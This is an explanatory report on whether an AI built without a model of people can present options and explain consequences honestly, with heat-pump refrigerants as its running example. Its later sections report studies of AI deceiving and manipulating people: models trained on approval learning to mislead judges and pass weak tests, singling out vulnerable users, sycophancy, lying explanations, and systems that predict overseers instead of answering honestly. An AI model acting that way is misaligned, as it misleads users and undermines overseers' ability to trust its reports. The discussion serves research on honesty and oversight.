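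Telling people about a nudge seems to help less than one might expect. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-regulation, reports that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when someone discloses it. Whether they already wanted the option does matter, so a nudge probably wouldn't easily persuade someone who firmly dislikes an option, whether or not it was disclosed.

### Fixing the format in advance

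If people decide beforehand how the system must describe every option, the system no longer chooses the wording. The simplest rules, which follow from the experiments above, are to describe both sides of every outcome, list the options in random order, and preselect nothing. Random order prevents any gas from systematically benefiting from being listed first. Preselecting nothing is harder than it looks, because something has to happen if the householder never replies. Even stopping work is a default, though it doesn't favour any of the gases.

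Other rules concern numbers. Suppose a propane heat pump comes with a gas alarm. In a given month, 0.1% of homes have a leak, and the alarm sounds in 90% of homes with a leak and 5% of homes without one. Many people guess that when the alarm sounds, the chance of a leak is near 90%. The same information can be given in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Of 10,000 homes, 10 have a leak, and the alarm sounds in 9 of them. It also sounds in about 500 of the other 9,990. So only 9 of about 509 alarms, or fewer than 2%, come from a leak.

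Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer tested this change on physicians in 1998, with diagnostic problems such as what a positive mammogram means. When the problems gave percentages, the physicians answered few correctly. With natural frequencies they did far better, though they still got more than half wrong. Psychologists discovered this advantage by trying both versions on people. A science-only AI could easily do the conversion, which takes only multiplication, but it would have no reason to prefer natural frequencies, because both versions contain the same information.

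A common denominator is also easy to calculate. Fire risks of 1 in 4,000 and 6 in 20,000 are easier to compare when written as 25 and 30 in 100,000. The rule has to specify the period as well. If those are yearly risks and a heat pump lasts 15 years, the lifetime risks are about 375 and 450 in 100,000, which look much more serious. Someone has to decide whether to require the yearly risk, the lifetime risk, or both.

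People often misread words for probabilities, even when scientists define them carefully. In IPCC reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means 10% or less. David Budescu and colleagues gave members of the public sentences from these reports and found that many took "very likely" to mean considerably less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. They still misread the terms when the official definitions were available. Their readings were closer to the intended meanings when the sentence itself gave the numerical range next to the words. The UN ozone assessment's statement that TFA levels are "generally significantly below" toxicity limits can probably be misread in the same way. A rule could require the measured level and the limit instead.

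Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggests a rule for systems that ask one question at a time. They gave 150 people two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss, and 73% chose that combination, while only 3% chose the opposite one. Adding up the results shows why this is a mistake:

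| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The less popular combination is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the totals, all of them chose the better combination. A system that asks about the refrigerant on Monday and the safety valve on Thursday could lead people into the same kind of mistake. It can avoid this by adding up the consequences of linked decisions and presenting the combinations, which again takes only arithmetic. But the list can get long, since five linked questions with four options each have 1,024 combinations.

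### Patient decision aids

Medicine has the most experience with such formats. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options for treatment or screening, including their benefits and harms, and helps patients think about what matters to them. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, quality criteria from researchers, clinicians and patients, contain many of the rules above. Under these standards, developers should give comparable detail on each option, use the same denominator and time period throughout, and describe outcomes in both positive and negative terms.

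Under the standards, developers should also find out what patients need to know, have patients and clinicians review drafts, and test the aid on people facing the decision. An aid that follows every formatting rule but was developed without involving patients is therefore incomplete. This counts against the idea that good formats come from general principles of logic and fairness, since developers also need to know where readers get confused.

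The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical trials, updated its review of decision aids in 2024. Compared with people who received usual care, those who used an aid knew more about their options, had more accurate ideas of the risks, and more often made choices that matched what they said was important to them. The aids' effect on which treatment people chose varied from one decision to another.

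These are good results for formats designed in advance, but they do not prove that the aids left patients unswayed. If fewer men choose a prostate cancer test after reading an aid, they may have learned about the harms of overtreatment, or they may have been swayed by the aid's emphasis on those harms. A trial that compares an aid with usual care cannot easily separate these explanations. Checking whether choices match patients' values helps somewhat, but researchers measure those values with questionnaires, whose wording could also sway the answers. A better check would compare two aids that give the same facts in different formats, as DeKay did with his gambles.

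Decision aids suggest a way to divide the work between people and a science-only AI. People study the audience, design a form and test it, and the AI fills in leak rates, warming figures and costs. The form contains a model of humans, since its rules reflect what people tend to misread. But the AI needs only fixed conventions to fill it in, which is the lowest level on the scale of human modelling.

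Freezing the form also makes checking easier. If the rules leave no freedom and the order comes from a random number that the system cannot influence, two programs with the same data must produce the same page. An auditor can run a second program and compare the pages without guessing anyone's intentions. This check won't detect false data or a biased form. A manufacturer of fluorinated gases would like a form with a large box for flammability and a small one for persistent pollution, and the AI would fill it in faithfully for every customer. But people can at least argue about the form in public before anyone uses it.

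The drawback is that the form gives every reader the same explanation. It will explain flammability classes to a gas engineer, and may still be too difficult for someone who struggles with numbers. Developers can prepare several versions and let readers pick one, so the system doesn't have to infer who is reading.

### Where a frozen format fails

A form works best for decisions that keep coming up. Many patients face the same choice about surgery, so developers have time to test an aid and researchers have records of what happened to earlier patients. Decisions in research and engineering often lack both the time for testing and the records. For example, R-1132(E), the little-studied gas that narrowly beat propane in McLinden and colleagues' figures, has no history of use in people's homes.

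Natural frequencies then become awkward to use. Suppose that 300 trial units have run for a year without a leak. "0 in 300" sounds like no risk, but even if the true leak rate were 1% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no leaks. The system could instead print "possibly as high as 1 in 100", which makes the new gas sound worse than a familiar gas with a known leak rate of 1 in 200, even though it may be much safer. A rule could require both statements, and statistics can justify each of them, but statistics cannot predict how a householder will interpret them together. The entry "toxicity not known" has the same problem, since one reader may take it as reassurance and another as a warning.

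A new technology can also cause a kind of harm that the form has no box for, as CFCs did when they damaged the ozone layer. Developers can add a space for "other effects", but then the system has to choose what to mention and how strongly to word it. The form was meant to remove those choices, and they return in just the cases where people know least and depend most on the description.

People can instead extend the form themselves. The system reports the new harm to a human team, which drafts an entry and tests it on readers. This keeps the model of human understanding outside the system, but it takes weeks or months, and a fast research system may produce new kinds of effect faster than people can test descriptions of them. The team also has to understand the science before it can describe it.

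## Can it explain consequences without a model of what people already believe?

Before a human team can tell householders about a newly discovered harm, the system has to explain the harm to the team. Explanation is probably the step where the case for modeling human understanding is strongest, because an explanation that helps one person can be useless to someone with different beliefs.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications on how people explain things and concluded that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. When a householder asks "why propane?", the answer should mention the climate if she is comparing it with the R-134a in her old heat pump, and high-pressure equipment if she is comparing it with carbon dioxide.

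Explanations are also selected, since an event may have countless causes but people expect to hear only one or two. Finally, explanations are social. Miller means by this that explainers fit them to what they think the listener believes, and a view of what the listener believes is by definition a human model.

Miller adds that causes explain better than statistics. The risk formats that help a householder read a leak rate correctly don't explain why propane leaks.

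His survey mostly covers everyday explanations of particular events and decisions, not the general theories that scientists explain to one another. It also describes how people explain things, which doesn't prove that no other way works. Textbook authors can explain refrigeration to readers they have never met, although they know roughly what students find difficult.

### Explaining by correcting mistakes

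*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this view of explanation into an algorithm for robots. The robot has a model of its task, which lists the starting conditions, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and the resources it uses. The person has her own idea of that model. If the robot's plan is the most efficient one in its own model but not in hers, the plan will puzzle her.

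An explanation is then a set of corrections to the person's model, all of them consistent with the robot's. It is complete if, in the corrected model,

cost of the robot's plan = lowest cost of any plan.

The ideal is the smallest complete explanation, since people find short ones easier to take in. In one example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who thinks it can just drive off needs to be told only that moving requires a tucked arm. She will then accept the plan, even though she doesn't know that moving also requires a crouch. The robot can leave out the crouch requirement because tucking its arm lowers its body anyway.

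The same method works for heat pumps. Suppose two householders, Anna and Ben, both want the lowest total cost over 15 years, and the system recommends propane over R-1234yf. Both know the correct figures for R-1234yf, but each is wrong about propane. All the figures are invented.

| Cost over 15 years | R-1234yf | Propane | Propane, as Anna sees it | Propane, as Ben sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
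| Purchase | £5,200 | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Electricity | £6,600 | £6,000 | £6,000 | £7,500 |
| Safety equipment | £100 | £300 | £2,000 | £300 |
| Inspections | £100 | £400 | £0 | £400 |
| Total | £12,000 | £11,700 | £13,000 | £13,200 |

Anna needs to hear that the safety equipment costs £300, which lowers her total for propane to £11,300. Ben needs to hear that the electricity costs £6,000, which lowers his total to £11,700. If the system mixed up the two explanations, neither would learn anything new, and both would still prefer R-1234yf. The system therefore needs to know what each of them believes to choose the right correction.

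The smallest explanation leaves Anna believing that inspections are free, so she now thinks propane saves her £700 when it saves £300. If she cares only about money, this error doesn't change her choice. But suppose she would pay up to £500 to have a mildly flammable gas at home instead of a highly flammable one, and has never mentioned it. With the correct figures she would choose R-1234yf, but after the explanation she chooses propane, even though everything the system told her was true.

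Chakraborti and colleagues also define a stricter kind of explanation, which must remain valid whatever the listener later learns about the remaining differences. This would not help Anna, because propane is still cheaper once she hears about the inspections, and so the system could leave them out under this rule too.

The underlying problem is that the algorithm stops when the listener accepts the plan. That makes sense for a robot whose operator has already set the goal, but at a decision point the facts do not make any one option best. Rather than argue for one gas, the system could explain which priorities would make each gas the best choice. For example, propane would be best for a buyer who cares only about cost, and carbon dioxide for one who wants a gas that neither burns nor forms TFA.

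A small change can turn this kind of explanation into lying. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) points out that if programmers drop the rule that corrections must match the robot's own model, the algorithm can pick false statements when they make the explanation shorter or easier. For a listener who has made both Anna's mistake about equipment and Ben's about electricity, one false claim that R-1234yf costs £15,000 would replace two true corrections. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) warns that mental models can enable manipulation, and gives the example of a personal assistant that knows its user well and tells her white lies to make her eat healthily.

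### Tests on people

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a second paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) then tested the method on students in a simulated search of a damaged building. They first asked 22 people to play the robot. Each justified 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on that map. The 12 people who could mark as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. The ten who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced the smallest complete explanation. So people can explain the way the algorithm does, but they seem to do it mainly when they have to be brief. Many also added notes in their own words, and some compared the route with alternatives.

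Another 27 people played the human commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They won 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation were right in the great majority of cases. This is encouraging, but the robot knew exactly which map each person had. The study measured only whether people judged the route correctly, so it would not have detected a leftover false belief like Anna's.

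The robot could sometimes avoid explaining by taking the route the person expected. Those routes cost 16 on average, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes, though the two averages come from different sets of problems. The robot also needs a model of the person to find a route she expects.

The best evidence on what a human model adds comes from Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues' *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with one of several kinds of help, and five more alone. The table shows their scores on the last five tasks, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

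| Help in the 14 middle tasks | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| The AI's choice, with reasons | 39% |
| The AI's choice compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| The AI's choice compared with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| The AI's choice compared with a predicted human answer | 47% |

Predicting what people would choose clearly helped more than explaining only the AI's choice. But it did not help significantly more than having participants give their own answer first, and its advantage over using a random alternative was only marginally significant. So a presenter that asks people what they had in mind may do almost as well as one that predicts it.

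The human model in this experiment was also very simple. It weighed a few features, such as how strenuous an exercise is, using a formula that the researchers fitted to other people's unaided choices. It made the same predictions for everyone, so a personalised model might do better.

Two other details are less reassuring. Participants felt more connected to the AI when it predicted their answer than when it responded to one they had given, and the researchers measured this feeling partly by asking about trust. The researchers also wanted the AI to make mistakes in about 29% of tasks without making them obvious, so they had it recommend the wrong answer that the human model rated most likely. They therefore used the same small model that supplied the comparisons that taught people to choose the errors people were least likely to notice.

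### Where the listener's model comes from

In their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues assume the robot already has the person's model, but admit that a real robot would have to learn it. Later researchers have tried to relax this assumption, usually by giving the system more information about people.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) drops the explicit list of a listener's beliefs. Its system learns from earlier feedback to predict how an explanation will affect listeners. Despite the title, the learned predictor is still a model of people, and it comes close to predicting their choices.

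A listener may also find the truth implausible. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) gives an example in which an explanation would fully account for a surprising fact, but the listener thinks it has only a 9% chance of being true, so hearing it may not resolve her confusion. A system that allows for this can add evidence or give a true but less important reason that she will accept more easily. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some explanations more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent. To choose between them, a system would need to know people's preferences as well as their beliefs.

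Newer work uses language models for this problem. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that a robot knows its user's model, because stating all their beliefs would be too much work for users. Instead, a language model takes the user's question and the robot's data and predicts where the user's model differs from the robot's. The robot then needs no explicit human model, but only because the language model has learned a great deal about people from their writing.

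*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side may be wrong. The person can interrupt the robot, or the robot can start the conversation when the person does something it did not expect. This seems fairer than treating every disagreement as the person's mistake. It would suit a householder who knows something about her house that the system doesn't.

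### Saying everything, or answering "why not?"

A system with no human model could state its whole technical model and leave the listener to find what is new to her. Printing the correct figures for the two gases would do this very well for Anna and Ben, but a real design may depend on thousands of facts. Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the listener can work out the best plan from a correct model as well as the robot can, which a householder given every equation behind a heat pump could not do.

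Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) that an explainer with no information about its user has to rely on luck or verbosity. They want language models to learn what each user knows and finds confusing during a conversation, as a good teacher does. They count even remembering that a user has never heard of gravitational waves as an implicit mental model of that user.

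They also concede that this approach may miss important behaviour in a model trying to deceive its users, and that a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle, unwanted ways. They suggest that methods that inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. This matters here because developers would restrict a science-only AI precisely when they are not sure they can trust it.

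Their argument is strongest against an explainer that gets only one attempt. If people can ask questions, they can supply the foil themselves. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a person's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. When Anna asks "why not R-1234yf?", a system using this method would find the best design that uses R-1234yf and compare it with the propane one. It would report that propane costs £200 less to buy and £600 less to run, but £200 more for safety equipment and £300 more for inspections.

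This answer corrects both of Anna's mistakes, including the one that the smallest explanation left in place. It would also correct Ben's, without the system detecting that either of them was mistaken. The system doesn't have to explain everything about refrigeration either. *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, citing the philosopher Peter Lipton, that a complete answer to a contrastive question only has to give the difference between the two cases.

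The drawback is that people don't ask about beliefs they never doubted. Someone who assumes that a propane heat pump is likely to explode may rule it out without asking "why not propane?" The system can partly solve this by showing all the comparisons before anyone asks. Four gases make only six pairs, but the 426 designs in the earlier example make 90,525. Each comparison may also contain dozens of differences, so the system still faces Miller's problem of selection on a smaller scale.

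A contrastive question also reveals what a person expected and where the gaps in her knowledge are, as Buçinca and colleagues note. A system that stores thousands of such questions would gradually build the model of people that its developers left out. The developers could prevent this fairly easily by having a fresh copy of the system answer each question and keep no record.

### Concepts that people do not have

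So far, the system and the householder have had different estimates of quantities familiar to both, such as the cost of electricity. A very capable science-only AI might also use concepts that nobody has named. It might track some combination of temperature, vibration and lubricant chemistry that no engineer has thought of, and use it to predict that a new refrigerant will ruin compressors. People who have no concept of this combination would learn nothing from seeing its value.

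One response is to teach people the new concept. Kim and colleagues describe work in which researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary for a concept that differs slightly from any human one, so that people can talk to the model about it. They also mention earlier work on teaching chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Chess players can test a new concept by playing, but a householder can't learn one by installing heat pumps repeatedly.

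The other response is to train the system to answer ordinary questions in ordinary language, which raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The aim is to train a capable system that honestly reports its beliefs, even about things the people asking cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem in 2021, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized it mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

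Suppose a heat pump has a gas alarm, and developers train a system to answer "Is there a leak?" People check its answers by looking at the alarm, which works perfectly throughout training. The system also receives readings of the pressure in the pipes. After training, the alarm breaks while gas is escaping.

| | Gas leaks, alarm works | No leak, alarm works | Gas leaks, alarm broken |
|---|---|---|---|
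| What people conclude | Leak | No leak | No leak |
| Honest system's answer | Leak | No leak | Leak |
| Answer of a system that predicts people | Leak | No leak | No leak |

Both systems score perfectly on the cases in the first two columns, which are the only ones training covers. They differ in the last column, which contains the cases where people most need an honest answer.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer y honest if it is the one the system considers most likely given everything it observes, so that

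P(y | what the system observes) ≥ P(y′ | what the system observes)

for every other possible answer y′. In the simplest case, a system that predicts people uses the same rule but replaces its own observations with those of the people checking it. In the last column, the falling pressure might put the chance of a leak at 95%, while the silent alarm alone would suggest 1%.

They prove two results about this kind of training. If the people checking answers make mistakes in a learnable pattern, any system that earns the best possible score in every situation must reproduce those mistakes. For example, if checkers routinely accept 90% as the chance of a leak when an alarm sounds, and the true figure is below 2%, the system will learn to answer 90%. So a developer could keep all psychology out of the training data and still teach the system how people misjudge risk, just by marking its answers.

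The other result applies when people never make a mistake during training but would make one in some other situation. If the training method doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems, it may produce one that predicts people. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is. It also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the unnamed concepts that made translation necessary.

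Developers could make the test harder by training the system on answers that a quick check, such as an alarm, confirms, and then asking about cases where the quick check is wrong but a slower one, such as an engineer testing the pipes, is right. A system that predicts what people conclude from the alarm would fail the test. A system that predicts what the engineer concludes would pass, but it might still mislead people about a leak that the engineer cannot find.

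### Would hiding information about people help?

The theorem allows an exception for training methods that favour honest systems. Keeping information about people out of a system might make training favour honesty, because people would be harder to predict and honest answers would be easier to learn by comparison. Christiano considered this idea, which he recognised as close to Kumar and Garrabrant's, and was mostly sceptical.

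Christiano agreed that hiding information about people would block one route to the wrong kind of system, in which the system answers questions by reusing a human model it already has for some other purpose. Without any information about people, it would have no such model to reuse. But he thought that in practice some information would inevitably leak in, because the things people make reveal how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. For example, a table of refrigerant data with columns for flammability and toxicity but none for smell suggests what people worry about. He thought moderate leakage might be harmless, but it made him uncomfortable.

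Hiding information doesn't block the other route, in which a system learns to translate from its own picture of the world to the one people have, and then reports what people would see. It can work out the human picture using only the questions and approved answers it trains on. In the alarm example, a system that had never encountered a fact about psychology could learn from the marking alone that "leak" is the right answer when the alarm sounds.

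He also compared the approach to security through obscurity, since it depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people well. But he accepted that hiding information defeats his particular arguments for why honest answers are hard to get, and said he might return to this approach if others failed.

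It would also be hard to check whether the hiding had worked. Developers could train a second program to extract facts about people from the system's internal states, and train the system until the extraction fails. But the second program might learn the facts on its own, and then its success would not be evidence that the system contains them. If developers prevent this by limiting the second program's training time or computing power, the system may be able to store the facts in a form that the second program can't extract. A cleaner experiment would repeat the training in worlds where people were different, which nobody can do.

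Christiano's objections seem strong against a system that answers open-ended questions. They matter less for one that only fills in leak rates and prices, because developers can train it on measurements instead of on people's judgments of its answers.

### Recent attempts at honest answers

Some researchers now try to get honest answers from systems that know a lot about people. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without having goals. It learns from all kinds of human writing, not only scientific texts. Before training, developers label each statement as true if they are sure of it, and otherwise as something that somebody wrote. Users can then ask whether a claim is true instead of what a person would say about it.

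Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, such a system may not reveal all of its knowledge but will not be confidently wrong. If it can't confirm that a refrigerant is harmless, people can decide not to use that refrigerant. He does not claim to have solved ELK.

This would be very useful if it held, but Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Bengio's design. The system might learn to predict which statements its developers would feel sure of. It would then be confidently wrong whenever they would be. Bengio himself cannot rule out that the system's statements might drift from their ordinary meaning.

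*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes the opposite approach to hiding information. During training, the system learns how good the oversight is in each case, across a range of quality. After training, its users ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking. The system needs a good idea of what better evaluators would notice, so this approach would hardly suit a science-only AI. The paper also cites evidence that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers have recovered truth-related information directly from a model's internal activity. The second finding is especially relevant because the impossibility theorem covers only training methods that evaluate a system by its behaviour.

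People can also find ways to observe what they could not observe before. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A system that suspects a gas alarm is broken can likewise suggest releasing a little gas beside it, so that people can see for themselves whether it works. Such tests work less well for slow, global harms. In 1930, chemists could have tested in a laboratory whether ultraviolet light releases chlorine from a CFC and whether chlorine destroys ozone, but only decades of measurements could have confirmed how much ozone the atmosphere would lose.

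## Does training a system to be understood also teach it to persuade?

Nobody knows how to specify exactly what makes an explanation clear, so developers who want a system to explain gas leaks well would probably show people several explanations, ask for ratings, and train the system to produce more of what people rate highly. But people can rate only how an explanation seems to them. The system learns whatever raises those ratings, which could include sounding certain as well as being clear.

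Suppose developers try three explanations of the propane heat pump on a large group of householders. The figures are invented.

| Explanation | Readers who can then state the leak risk | Readers who choose propane | Average rating for clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of all the figures | 60% | 40% | 6.1 |
| The figures and a comparison with a household fridge | 80% | 55% | 7.4 |
| The fridge comparison and "nothing to worry about" | 35% | 75% | 8.2 |

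Training on ratings would favour the third explanation, which leaves readers knowing the least, while training on a comprehension test would favour the second. The second explanation also leads more people to choose propane than the plain table does, because it corrects a mistaken fear, so a rise in acceptance doesn't prove that a system is steering people.

Real ratings seem to have this weakness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed politics with human or AI persuaders and then rated them. People's sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Training a system on people's answers to "how much did you learn?"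 would not select for truth.

### Where Shah changed his mind

Shah first held a stronger version of his view that a system's task matters more than its training feedback. At the start of his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, he thought developers could use iterated amplification to build a very capable physics system with little knowledge of people. In this method, people with AI assistants break hard questions into easier ones, and a system learns from the results.

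Garrabrant's point about oversight changed his mind, because human overseers also judge how the work is done. There seems to be no correct way to judge a process independently of humans, so feedback on the process gives the system information about its judges even when the subject is physics.

A test rig that measures a heat pump's efficiency gives the same reading whoever reads it. But an engineer who grades the AI's reasoning about the compressor may prefer familiar methods, short arguments and a confident tone. After thousands of grades, the AI will have learned a lot about what engineers like.

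Training can provide only a small amount of information about people. In an experiment described below, one reward model (a program that predicts human ratings) learned from 38,716 comparisons between pairs of answers. Each comparison reveals at most one bit about which answer people prefer, so the whole set contains less than five kilobytes of this information, or about two pages of text. But all of it is about what people approve of, which is what a persuader needs to know.

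Garrabrant and Shah both thought that amplification, and a related method in which AI systems debate before a human judge, would lose most of their purpose without process-level feedback. Garrabrant hoped that people doing amplification would follow procedures so strict that well-intentioned aliens could replace them. A grader who checks only whether an explanation gives a number, a unit and a time period comes close to this, and reveals little about human taste. Shah became slightly more interested in systems that do not model people, but still would not have put resources into them.

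Developers of a presenter cannot avoid the problem by rewarding only results. A heat pump's result is a temperature or an electricity bill, but an explanation's result is what somebody understood. Even from a comprehension test, the system can learn which wordings influence people. The test is still better than a satisfaction score, because a reader can be satisfied without understanding anything.

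### Rewarding approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how this can go wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on ratings, developers collect human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model.

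Wen and colleagues trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained to predict people's judgments of similar answers and one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because they had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests.

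They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. The 35 judges of the reading questions had three minutes for each answer, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct judgments. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
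|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. On the reading questions, they learned to invent better evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on running tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

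The programming result matters most for a science-only AI because the reward used no human ratings. The reward consisted of only two tests, chosen to resemble the way people check programs. This was apparently enough to teach the model to get past human judges, without giving it any facts about psychology.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The models then gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. However, their explanations for the reading questions were generally unconvincing, and many judges said they were unsure. This is roughly what one would expect, since nothing in the training encouraged useful explanations.

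There is now serious doubt about how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the percentages in the table don't show how often a well-built system would do so. The comparison with rewards for correct answers comes from the same project, so it needs repeating too.

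### Users who are easy to mislead

Williams and Carroll (2024) had already found some evidence for that incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

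Manipulation of vulnerable users would be hard to notice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users. Average approval would not help much either, because even if manipulation raised approval among vulnerable users from 50% to 100%, overall approval would rise by only one point.

The researchers simulated the users and chose their weaknesses, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many real people are vulnerable. It does show that a system can learn to single out such people if they exist and it can recognise them. A presenter might recognise an anxious householder if it reads their messages, but not if it receives only leak rates and prices, however its developers reward it.

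OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the new model was slightly off, but users in small trials liked it, and OpenAI released it.

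Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated flattering replies as better and trusted them more. Ordinary ratings can therefore reward flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy. A householder who hints that she is leaning towards propane might get a better explanation of its advantages than of its risks, and rate the answer highly.

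### Discarding versions instead of training on ratings

Developers could keep ratings out of training altogether, but they would still read the system's questions and discard versions whose questions they disliked. This puts some pressure on the system to please them. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was much weaker than the pressure from training, and a more recent argument supports their view.

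*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* describes a hypothetical case in which 90% of the ideas for training an AI produce a misaligned one, which here could mean one that steers people. A test passes 90% of the aligned systems. Suppose it also passes 10% of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 systems, nine of the ten aligned ones and nine of the 90 misaligned ones will pass. A system that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. If developers instead train every system until it passes, and this teaches the misaligned ones to pass without changing their aims, the chance that a passing system is aligned is only 10%.

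A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to treating training and testing as wholly separate. Ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signs of alignment, since few things are completely unrelated to it. Developers have to choose which signs to train on and which to reserve for testing, and the reserved signs determine what they can still measure. For example, they might train a presenter on a strict checklist and save a comprehension test for the finished system.

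The strength of the pressure also depends on how often selection happens. Choosing the best of 16 versions gives a system at most four bits of information about its developers' taste, far less than 38,716 comparisons can give. But a program can select far more often, even at every sentence.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. A language model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. For two open-source models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points without changing the language models themselves. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. A separate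 program could therefore make a scientific system more persuasive by choosing among its drafts, even if the system itself had learned nothing about people.

### Personal details or facts?

The same study has the best measurements of what makes AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The table shows how much each change added to the average shift in opinion.

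| Change | Added shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Using information about the individual | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Letting a reward model choose the replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

The researchers personalised the conversations by giving the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that also included details such as age and party, or giving those details to the reward model. None of these methods added more than one point.

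They also compared eight instructions for how to persuade. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that rely more on psychology did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on personal experience and sympathetic listening.

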